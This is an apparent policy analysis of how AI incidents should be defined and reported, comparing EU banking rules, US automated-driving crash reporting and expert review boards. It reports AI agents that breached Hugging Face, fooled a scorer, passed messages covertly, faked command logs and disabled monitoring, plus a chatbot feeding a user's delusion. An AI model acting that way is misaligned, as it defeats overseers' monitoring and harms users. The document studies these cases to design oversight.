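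After release, any event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident, and the developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If a malicious user gets the system to guide them through an attack on an electricity substation, the developer must report it even if the attack doesn't cause a power cut.

This method gives each new system its own criteria, so lawmakers do not have to foresee every product. However, these criteria are less fixed than the ones Ortega borrows from. Investigators can establish whether a turbine threw debris, but whether an event "weakens a claim" is a matter of degree. If one user with some security training gets past the safeguards once, two engineers could disagree about whether the claim still stands. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence to later research and accepts that some events will be hard to classify even with the document.

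### How European banks classify an incident

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report "major" incidents involving information and communication technology (ICT). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" for twenty types of firm, from banks to insurers. The drafting process illustrates Kaplow's point about the cost of writing rules. The EU's three financial supervisors drafted the text with the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Central Bank, held public consultations, analysed the costs and benefits, and asked four stakeholder groups for advice.

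A firm first checks whether the incident affected critical services. An incident counts as doing so if it affected systems that support a critical or important function, or a financial service that needs authorisation or supervision, or if someone maliciously gained unauthorised access to the firm's network. If none of these applies, the incident is not major, whatever its other effects.

If critical services were affected, an intrusion that may lead to data loss is major without anything further. The preamble explains that an intrusion can have serious consequences even when its effects are not yet known. Any other incident must meet at least two of six thresholds:

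- **Clients and transactions:** more than 10 per cent of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30 per cent of the financial counterparties involved; more than 10 per cent of the average daily number or value of transactions; or any client or counterparty that the firm has identified as especially relevant.
- **Reputation:** media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business.
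- **Duration:** more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in services that support critical functions.
- **Geography:** an impact in at least two EU member states.
- **Data:** damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- **Cost:** losses that exceed €100,000 or are likely to.

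A firm must treat two or more incidents that individually fall short of the test as one major incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test. It must check for such groups every month, although the smallest firms are exempt.

Suppose a bank's payment service has 500,000 users, and the bank uses a general-purpose model to screen their payments for fraud. One morning in March, after an update, the model wrongly holds thousands of ordinary payments. Staff switch it off and release all the payments within 50 minutes. Customers complain, and compensation and overtime cost €45,000. In May the same fault returns. Payments are an authorised service, so both failures meet the first test. Nobody broke in, so the bank checks the thresholds.

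| Threshold | March | May | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients: over 10% or 100,000 | 15,000 (3%) | 19,000 (3.8%) | At most 34,000 (6.8%) |
| Transactions: over 10% of daily average | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Reputation | **Met:** repeated complaints | **Met:** repeated complaints | **Met** |
| Downtime: over 2 hours | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Member states: two or more | One | One | One |
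| Data | No damage | No damage | No damage |
| Cost: over €100,000 | €45,000 | €70,000 | **Met:** €115,000 |
| **Result** | Not major | Not major | **Major** |

The bank must report after the second failure, and no one has to decide whether blocking people's payments was "serious". The model's developer has no duty to report under DORA, which binds financial firms. Gomez and colleagues present these thresholds as a middle way between the AI Act's undefined terms and California's very high figures.

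The bank still has to judge whether both failures had the same cause, which may be difficult if the developer does not explain its updates. Before that, it has to judge whether the event counts as an ICT-related incident, meaning one that compromised the security of the firm's systems. An outage probably qualifies, but a chatbot that recommends a bad investment may not.

The supervisors, including the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), published their first annual count of major incidents in June 2026. According to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), financial firms reported 3,383 incidents, or 0.18 per firm. About a third had effects across borders, and only 10 per cent were related to cybersecurity. The direct impact on clients and transactions was generally limited.

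The thresholds have not overwhelmed the authorities with reports, which averaged 282 a month across the whole EU. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the figures as the first incident baseline for the EU's financial system. The baseline is rough, however, because reporting practices were inconsistent across the EU, as another law firm, Pillsbury (2026), notes, even though every firm used the same numerical thresholds. Most reports came from the credit and payments sectors, but GRC Report's *DORA's First Incident Report Reveals a Financial System Tied Together* relays the authorities' warning against treating those sectors as uniquely vulnerable. Many of these firms had to report incidents under earlier rules, so they may be more used to reporting.

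### Crashes involving automated driving

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has run a system of this kind since June 2021. Before then, it had few timely sources of information on crashes involving automation, and these varied by manufacturer. Its Standing General Order names the companies that must report and distinguishes two technologies. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A "Level 2" assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay engaged throughout.

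Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company works through these questions:

1. Was a vehicle equipped with its system involved in a crash on a public road in the United States?
2. Was the system engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end?
3. Did anyone die or go to hospital for treatment, did a vehicle strike a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or did an airbag deploy? If the vehicle had an automated driving system, did any vehicle need towing away?

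If the answer to all three is yes, the company has five calendar days to report. The company must include less severe crashes involving an automated driving system in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. It must also include crashes below that figure if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object.

The 30-second window replaces the question of whether the system caused the harm, which causes the most trouble in the AI laws. A robotaxi that another driver hits from behind at a red light may not be at fault at all, but its operator still reports the crash if someone goes to hospital. NHTSA accepts such reports because it can examine causes later, and companies do not spend the first five days arguing about causes.

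The five days start when a company receives "notice", which means information from any source, including news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Outsiders can check much of this. NHTSA publishes data from the reports monthly and lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative. A journalist who knows that a robotaxi injured a cyclist can look for a matching report. Common triggers also let researchers pool crashes from different companies. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) does this with 1,493 separate crashes.

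The reporting triggers have changed over time. A 2023 amendment made some changes the industry had sought, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The 2025 amendment went further, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Companies previously had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and ten days to send an update. They now have five days to report, and send an update only when they learn something materially new. A Level 2 crash no longer counts merely because a vehicle needed towing. Crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems used to count regardless of damage, but those causing only minor damage no longer do. Companies also no longer file duplicate reports on the same crash or monthly reports that nothing happened.

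NHTSA made the changes because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the one-day deadline, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. In the most notable cases, most companies contacted the agency directly anyway. NHTSA now estimates the annual burden at 19,208 hours, about 39 per cent less than the previous 31,319. In draft comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators supports keeping the order but notes that some changes expand safety coverage while others narrow the range of reportable crashes.

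The number of reports was bound to fall after 16 June 2025, regardless of any change in road safety, because the amendment removed duplicates, empty monthly returns and two groups of crashes. Comparing raw totals from before and after that date is therefore a poor measure of safety. An analyst can partly correct for the change by counting only the older crashes that would still qualify today, because the order defines its triggers in terms of recorded facts. If a panel's sense of what was serious changed, an analyst could make the same correction only if the panel had recorded its reasons in detail.

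Even if the reporting triggers stay the same, incident counts can't be converted into rates without data on use. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company that reports twice as many crashes as another may have driven ten times as far. Counts of AI incidents would have the same problem unless developers also disclosed how much people used their models.

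The order's supporters include Consumer Reports, which calls mandatory incident reporting essential to NHTSA's safety work. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* sought approval to continue collecting the reports for another three years.

### Pre-registering criteria for a model

A developer could take parts from both systems and publish its criteria before releasing a model. Each criterion would need an outcome, a data source, a counting rule, a time window and someone outside the company to check it. The table gives two invented examples, one for harm to users and one for a failure of control that has not yet hurt anyone.

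| | Dangerous dosage advice | Interference with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | A hospital admits someone who followed dosage advice from a product running on the model | A coding agent stops, edits or bypasses a logging tool without recorded permission, outside a test |
| **Data source** | Complaints to the developer and its business customers; press and court reports | The agent's recorded actions, compared automatically with its permissions |
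| **Counting rule** | Cases with the same apparent cause form one incident, and the report gives the number of people | Each run of the agent counts once |
| **Time window** | Admission within 14 days of the advice; related cases over six months | Each calendar month |
| **Who checks** | An auditor who can read the complaints file | An evaluator who can inspect a sample of the logs |

The man who took too much paracetamol on a chatbot's advice meets the first criterion. Once the pharmacy chain passes on his complaint, the developer only has to confirm the admission and the dates, without deciding whether two nights in hospital are serious or how much blame belongs to the chain's instructions. The 14-day limit is arbitrary, and someone admitted on the fifteenth day would not qualify, but everyone would know that beforehand and could argue for a longer limit.

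The second criterion would cover the coding agent that switches off a logging tool, a case open to dispute under California's law. The developer would need to establish only that the agent touched the tool without permission. The nuclear plant's report on its containment works the same way, since the operator reports the loss of a safeguard without estimating how close the plant came to disaster.

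Registering criteria would have little value if the developer could rewrite them after an event. The developer would have to file a dated copy with an authority, and any change would apply only to later events. NHTSA applies this principle to its own order. The 2025 amendment left earlier versions enforceable, so a company that failed to report a crash in 2024 cannot rely on the looser 2025 rules.

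### How companies could game the criteria

Defenders of fixed criteria argue that a vague definition is easier to exploit than a precise one, because a company can declare that an event was not serious. A company that knows the exact numerical threshold can arrange to stay just below it, but they point out that this requires doing something an investigator might find, such as filing several small incidents with one cause.

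American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split large deposits to avoid the reports until Congress made doing so a crime. An AI developer could similarly treat one faulty update as forty small incidents at forty business customers. DORA addresses this with its rule on adding incidents together. It also sets an absolute threshold of 100,000 clients, which an incident at a very large firm can meet even if it affects only a small percentage of the firm's clients. But the firm itself identifies the apparent root cause, so it could describe two related failures differently, or the second could happen to fall just outside the six-month limit. An authority could limit the problem of differing descriptions by grouping the reports itself.

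A company can also avoid triggering a threshold by not collecting data. NHTSA acknowledges that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one whose cars do not, because it learns of more of them. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer with poor data may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. The order does not require the manufacturer to investigate further. Careful monitoring therefore makes a company look worse under these rules, though this does not prove that any manufacturer has limited its data collection to avoid reports.

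DORA handles missing data better. If a bank cannot determine how many clients or transactions an incident affected, it must estimate the number from comparable periods. It must also estimate unknown costs. AI developers could face the same duty. A developer that samples one conversation in a thousand and finds three dangerous answers would have to report an estimate of about 3,000, with its margin of error. The pre-registered data source also helps, because an auditor can check whether the company stopped collecting the data it had promised to collect.

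A report can mislead even when the trigger works. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Because of the trigger, investigators had a dated filing to compare with video of the crash.

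Ortega's proposal has its own weakness, as Ortega concedes in a footnote. If an incident is any event that weakens a safety claim, a developer has an incentive to make as few claims as possible. A company that promised nothing about malware could say that malware written with its model weakened no claim. Ortega suggests that the agency receiving the reports should also review each national security case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Helping a novice spread malware would clearly weaken that claim.

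This would probably stop the crudest evasion, but broad claims are harder to test against facts than narrow ones. To test a claim about "unacceptable" risk, someone has to decide after the event how much risk was acceptable, which is the kind of decision the criteria were meant to avoid. The agency could make this easier by requiring specific claims under each broad one, but it would then need enough expertise to notice which specific claims were missing.

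## The case for expert review after the event

Even with fixed criteria, some judgements must wait until after the event, such as whether two failures at a bank had the same cause. Supporters of expert review would give these decisions to a panel of qualified people who can examine the evidence and have no stake in the product. The panel would also decide whether the event was serious.

Expert review makes most sense for failures that nobody thought to list. Doctors could list serious drug reactions well because they had long known what harmful drugs do to people, but experience with AI agents goes back only a few years. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages through a store of software packages. Some also learned to make their activity records show one command while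 they ran another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. California's "deceptive techniques" category might cover this, but applying even that fixed category takes judgement.

Other harms have no natural unit. Under the four-fifths rule for discrimination in hiring, American regulators generally treat a test as having an adverse impact if one group passes at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. The rule detects a gap but does not measure how serious it is, and a ratio of 75 per cent is more serious for disability benefits than for a summer job. Loss of dignity is even harder to count. If a boy uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate and shows it to three friends, the number of viewers is a poor measure of the harm to her.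 Hours of use do not measure emotional dependence either, since someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day may do so because it helps or because she cannot stop.

The same output can also be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) mentions Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took down after it reportedly gave bad eating advice. According to press reports at the time, it advised users to cut calories and weigh themselves every week. Dieting apps give the same advice to people who come to no harm, but this advice could contribute to a relapse in someone recovering from anorexia. A criterion could name that group of users, but its drafters would then need similar clauses for every other vulnerable group and every topic that might hurt them.

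### A delusion that no threshold settles

Suppose a woman who lives alone talks to a companion chatbot for two or three hours every night. In the second month she says a former colleague may be sending her signals through the songs on a local radio station. The chatbot's maker has instructed it to be warm and supportive, and it tells her she notices things other people miss. Over the next ten weeks it helps her log the songs and find patterns in them. She resigns from her job, stops answering her sister's calls and twice waits outside the colleague's house. Her sister persuades her to see a psychiatrist, who treats her without admitting her to hospital. The sister sends the conversations to the chatbot's maker.

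Nobody died, went to hospital or suffered a bodily injury. The woman lost perhaps €9,000 in wages, far below any financial threshold in the laws or in DORA. The EU's "serious harm to health" criterion may well cover her, but only once someone decides that her illness was serious and that the chatbot contributed to it.

Other fixed criteria would work no better. She exchanged 4,000 messages with the chatbot, but a novelist writing about a stalker could exchange as many and get nearly the same replies. A criterion based on a psychiatric diagnosis would miss her case if she couldn't get an appointment, and it would include users who were already ill and whom the chatbot had urged to see a doctor.

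A panel could read the conversations to see whether the chatbot introduced the delusion, elaborated on it or merely failed to challenge it. It could ask the psychiatrist whether the patient had been ill before, and the maker whether other users had complained. If she had had a similar episode every autumn for ten years, and the chatbot had repeatedly suggested calling her doctor, most panels would probably not call the event serious. If this was her first episode and the chatbot had told her that doctors would not understand, most panels probably would call it serious. Two competent panels might disagree about cases in between.

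"The chatbot discourages a user from seeking medical help" would make a good fixed criterion, but drafters are more likely to think of it after reading several cases like hers. Judging case by case first and writing a rule later fits Kaplow's reasoning about frequency.

### How a board would handle her case

Clinical trials already have a detailed procedure for expert review. In a large trial of a heart drug, hundreds of hospitals may report suspected heart attacks, and their doctors do not all apply the diagnosis the same way. The sponsor therefore appoints an endpoint adjudication committee, a group of specialists who classify the events the trial counts. A written charter, agreed before they see any cases, defines a heart attack and lists the documents they need. Staff collect the scans, blood tests and discharge letters and remove anything that would reveal whether the patient received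 the drug or a placebo. Typically, two specialists classify each case separately. If they disagree, a third specialist or the full committee decides.

These specialists have a narrower task than a board that decides whether an AI incident was serious. They decide whether a patient's chest pain met the charter's definition of a heart attack, after someone else has decided that heart attacks count. An AI board would need comparable guidance in its charter, such as a list of the factors that make psychological harm more or less serious.

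*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is the fullest guide to setting up such a board for an AI company. The boards it discusses mostly advise directors, oversee model releases and review risk management, but a board that judges incidents involves the same choices about members, voting and funding.

The woman's case reaches a board only if someone refers it. If the chatbot's maker were the only one able to refer cases, it could hold back the worst ones. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, accepts cases from both users and Meta and chooses which to hear. An AI board could take referrals from her sister, her psychiatrist, a regulator or an employee of the maker. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers if employees know about it and trust it.

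No panel could read every complaint about a popular chatbot, so its staff would need to filter them. In heart trials, hospitals refer every case that meets a broad criterion, such as a raised level of a particular protein in the blood. The panel's staff might similarly pass on any complaint that mentions a psychiatric appointment or a lost job. Even a system based on expert judgement would probably use some fixed criteria to select cases for review.

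The staff would then put together a file containing the full conversations, the maker's instructions to the chatbot, the version of the model, any warnings from monitoring software, earlier complaints and, with the woman's consent, her medical records. They could remove the company's name and the press coverage, but this would hide less than in a drug trial, because a panel member might recognise a famous case or the chatbot's style. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents, and they advise boards to check several sources against one another.

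For this case the panel would need at least a psychiatrist, an engineer who can read the records, a lawyer and someone who knows how people use companion chatbots. A company could keep a larger pool and draw each panel from it. Most of the boards Schuett and colleagues examined had between 10 and 20 members, although Google's had eight and Meta's 22. The time members can give matters as much as their number. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, had only two official meetings a year, too few for incidents with a reporting deadline.

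Two members could first read the file separately, as in a clinical trial, and send it to the full panel only if they disagreed. Schuett and colleagues note that a high quorum or majority requirement can bias a board towards inaction. Suppose a board of eleven needs two-thirds of all its members, which is eight votes, to declare an incident serious. If three members are away, a single dissenter can block the decision. Meta's board decides by a majority of the members present, so under its rule five of the eight would be enough. An AI board's charter could also require the company to report any case on which the board reaches no decision.

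After the vote, the board would publish its reasons without identifying the woman. If it had called the case serious mainly because the chatbot helped her build the log for ten weeks, other developers would know to look for similar long conversations. Published reasons would also make it harder for the board to treat two companies differently without anyone noticing. Under the charter of Meta's board, earlier decisions are highly persuasive when the facts are substantially similar, and an AI board could adopt the same rule. It would need some freedom to depart from earlier decisions, because a ruling about one generation of chatbots may fit the next one badly. After thirty consistent rulings, a legislator could use them to write a fixed criterion.

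A contract can make an external board's decisions binding on a company, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is a claim for breach of that contract. Schuett and colleagues found in 2023 that only Meta's board could make binding decisions, and those concerned individual pieces of content. A board's verdict would create a duty to report to an authority only if a law gave it that effect.

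### Accident investigators and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The best-known public bodies for expert review are in transport. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The board can compel companies to produce evidence. A manufacturer's engineers may help establish the facts, because they know the machine, but the board's staff write the analysis. Parties to a lawsuit for damages cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence, which gives people less reason to stay silent.

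Dixon and Frase explain that the board draws on flight recorders and similar devices, and that it can recommend safety measures but cannot order anyone to adopt them. Regulators such as NHTSA have that power. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents in the same way, and want developers to build the equivalent of a flight recorder into their systems. Investigators could then reconstruct what an agent did without relying on the developer's account.

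Accident boards are better evidence for letting experts determine what caused an incident than for letting them decide whether it was serious. Aviation regulations define an accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage, and "serious injury" includes any that requires a hospital stay of more than 48 hours beginning within seven days of the injury. An aircraft operator therefore does not wait for the NTSB to decide whether a crash was serious enough to report. The board uses its judgement afterwards to work out what went wrong and what should change.

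The US Cyber Safety Review Board had more discretion over what to review. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, with members from government and from technology and security companies. Its task was to review "significant" cyber incidents. The official definition, which Dixon and Frase reproduce, covers incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests that include national security, the economy and public confidence. Someone has to judge whether such harm is likely, because the definition sets no threshold in victims or dollars.

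The board's most important review concerned a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Counting the stolen emails could not have shown that the culture was inadequate. However, the board could not compel evidence and depended on companies to cooperate. Some members also worked for Microsoft's competitors, so the board had to manage their conflicts of interest.

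In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including this board. The members were still investigating how hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies. The board existed under an executive order, so the new administration could dismiss its members without asking Congress. The NTSB has firmer protection because an act of Congress governs it.

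### METR's six days at OpenAI

The closest thing to expert review of a major AI incident came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Later that month, The Decoder reported, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally through independent researchers. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed that METR would investigate this one. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices for a visit that everyone expected to last two days.

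OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in all. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and written reasoning. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board, and this set overlapped with the first. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

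The extra visits changed what they understood. At first they took "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of a joint project. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, which turned out to be one of the main organisers.

METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. They had worked out how to generate the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked command outputs, all of which appeared to be small tests. The investigators could not rule out having missed more sophisticated fakes.

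According to The Decoder, OpenAI had earlier said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In either case, the break-in would meet a criterion based on unauthorised access. A panel might reasonably find METR's explanation more worrying, because agents that study how to deceive an evaluation may also weaken other safety tests.

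The investigation had serious limits, most of which METR sets out itself:

- **Questions.** The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
- **Access.** The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.
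- **Analysis.** The transcripts were so long that the three investigators handed much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they describe as significantly worse than that of human researchers.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred.

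METR states that, except where the report says so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also conducted its own inquiry and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming it was not part of their task.

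None of the seven questions was about whether the incident was serious. To judge that, a board would have needed to examine some matters that the agreement excluded, above all the extent of the breach. The investigation shows that outside experts can reconstruct a very complicated event in about four weeks if the company cooperates, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge how serious one is.

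### Whoever appoints the board

Critics often object that an expert review board serves whoever appoints it. The appointer may choose the members, pay them, decide what they see, set their questions, edit their report and dismiss them. Any one of these powers may soften the board's verdict.

A company's internal board is the most exposed to pressure from management. Its members are employees, so they can find things out quickly, but Schuett and colleagues note that managers can disband the board at will and that members have little protection if they recommend something unpopular. Outside advisers may have no more power. Google shut down an external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about two of its members. At Axon, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board resigned in 2022 because the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without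 consulting them. Their resignations drew attention to the plan, but members can protest this way only once.

To protect a board, Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, never because of how the member decided a case. They also prefer indirect funding. Meta, for example, pays for its board several years in advance through a separate trust, which makes it harder to threaten the budget after an unwelcome decision.

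A contracted evaluator works for a separate organisation with its own reputation, but the evaluator's independence depends heavily on the contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company wants its evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six equipment and space in its offices but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

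OpenAI offered less in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. But a critic told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that under the actual terms none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, but concludes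 that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one contract. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to review the company's internal tests for problems such as deception. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

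Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would have blocked publication of most of the August investigation, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

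Some terms do protect the assessors. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which requests the company refused. Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of that work. Readers can then see where an assessor could not look, even if they never learn what was there.

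But a contract cannot remove the need to stay on good terms with the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges a related pressure in its August report. It relies on good working relationships with companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, even though the agreement did not require such caution and METR had refused payment. METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

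A public body with legal powers can investigate without an invitation. It can demand the logs, set its own questions and publish unwelcome findings without losing access to the next case. But governments can put pressure on their own appointees, as the end of the Cyber Safety Review Board showed, and few governments employ people who can read a thousand agent transcripts. A regulator could hire METR or Apollo Research to read them, paid from a levy on all developers. The company would then have to open its records to reviewers it had not chosen and who would not need its goodwill to get their next job.

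## The case for reporting early and judging seriousness later

An expert panel may need weeks to work out what happened, and an authority that waits for the panel's verdict may be too late to warn anyone. A third approach therefore has the company decide quickly whether to report, using a low threshold, and leaves the authority, or a panel working for it, to decide later how serious the event was.

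The break-in at Hugging Face shows how long it can take to judge an incident's seriousness. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible, and METR published its account of their motives in late August. Nobody could have known in May how serious the agents' behaviour would turn out to be, but a short notice then might have prompted an authority to ask what the agents were doing.

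Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that American state laws are wrong to make companies judge how serious an incident is before they report it. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event points to greater risk, without the details that a report is supposed to supply.

Drug trials go only halfway towards this, because a sponsor has to establish that a reaction was serious before it reports.

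### What a needless report costs, and a missed incident

The case for a low reporting threshold rests on comparing two possible mistakes. Suppose a company learns of an event and thinks it has probability *p* of being serious. If the company reports the event and it turns out to be minor, the company and the authority both waste staff time, a loss of *F*. If the company doesn't report the event and it turns out to be serious, the loss is *M*, the further harm that a report would have prevented. *M* excludes harm already done, because no report can undo it.

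The expected cost of reporting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of silence is *p* × *M*. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed incident is 100 times as bad as a needless report, the threshold for reporting is a probability of 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Suppose the developer behind the pharmacy chain's chatbot hears about the paracetamol complaint and estimates a 5 per cent chance that the same error is reaching customers elsewhere. That chance is small, but it is about five times the threshold, so the developer should report.

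Nobody has measured these costs for AI, and the threshold is sensitive to them:

| Cost of a missed incident, if a needless report costs 1 | Report above this probability | Reports per serious incident, if all only just clear the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,001 |

A company left to itself would use different numbers. A needless report exposes it to bad publicity and lawsuits, while most of the harm from a missed incident falls on other people. If the company rates the harm to itself at 20 for a needless report and 5 for a missed incident, it will report only when it is at least 80 per cent sure that the event is serious. This is a reason for the law to set the reporting threshold.

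A low bar also creates work. If 1 in 100 reports turns out to be serious, an agency has to read 10,000 reports to find 100 serious incidents. At half an hour each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year. On the costs above, the 9,900 needless reports would cost 9,900 and missing all 100 serious incidents would cost 10,000, so the system would save only 100. However, this is close to the worst case under a 1 per cent bar. If companies estimate the probabilities reasonably well, many of the incidents they report will have well over a 1 per cent chance of being serious, and more than 1 in 100 will turn out to be.

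The formula also assumes that somebody reads every report. If the agency has staff to read only 2,000 of the 10,000 reports and picks them at random, it will find about 20 of the 100 serious incidents. Reporting a serious incident then prevents only a fifth as much harm on average, and the threshold rises from 1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent. How low the threshold should be therefore depends on how well the agency can sort the reports it receives.

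### Reporting what outsiders would learn most from

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates are unexpected events, events that reveal advanced capabilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Companies would have to report the theft of a model or loss of control over one even if no harm followed, much as countries must always notify the World Health Organization of a short list of diseases.

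This test differs from a lower threshold of harm. An authority might learn less from a death caused by a well-understood kind of chatbot error than from an agent's harmless escape from a test environment. An authority that wanted reports of both would need a separate criterion for deaths.

The test has a weakness, because the company would be the first to say what was surprising. A developer could claim that it had always expected its agents to probe their surroundings. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited similar vagueness in NHTSA's rules about which safety defect documents they had to hand over. The carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and maintained that the problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem NHTSA had identified.

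To deal with this, Arnold and Llerena would let a regulator refine the list by adding new kinds of event and dropping old ones once people understood them. After the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, a regulator could require a report whenever an agent reaches the internet from a test environment that should have no access to it. An engineer could apply that fixed criterion without deciding whether the event was surprising. The broad test would then matter mainly for events that nobody had thought to list.

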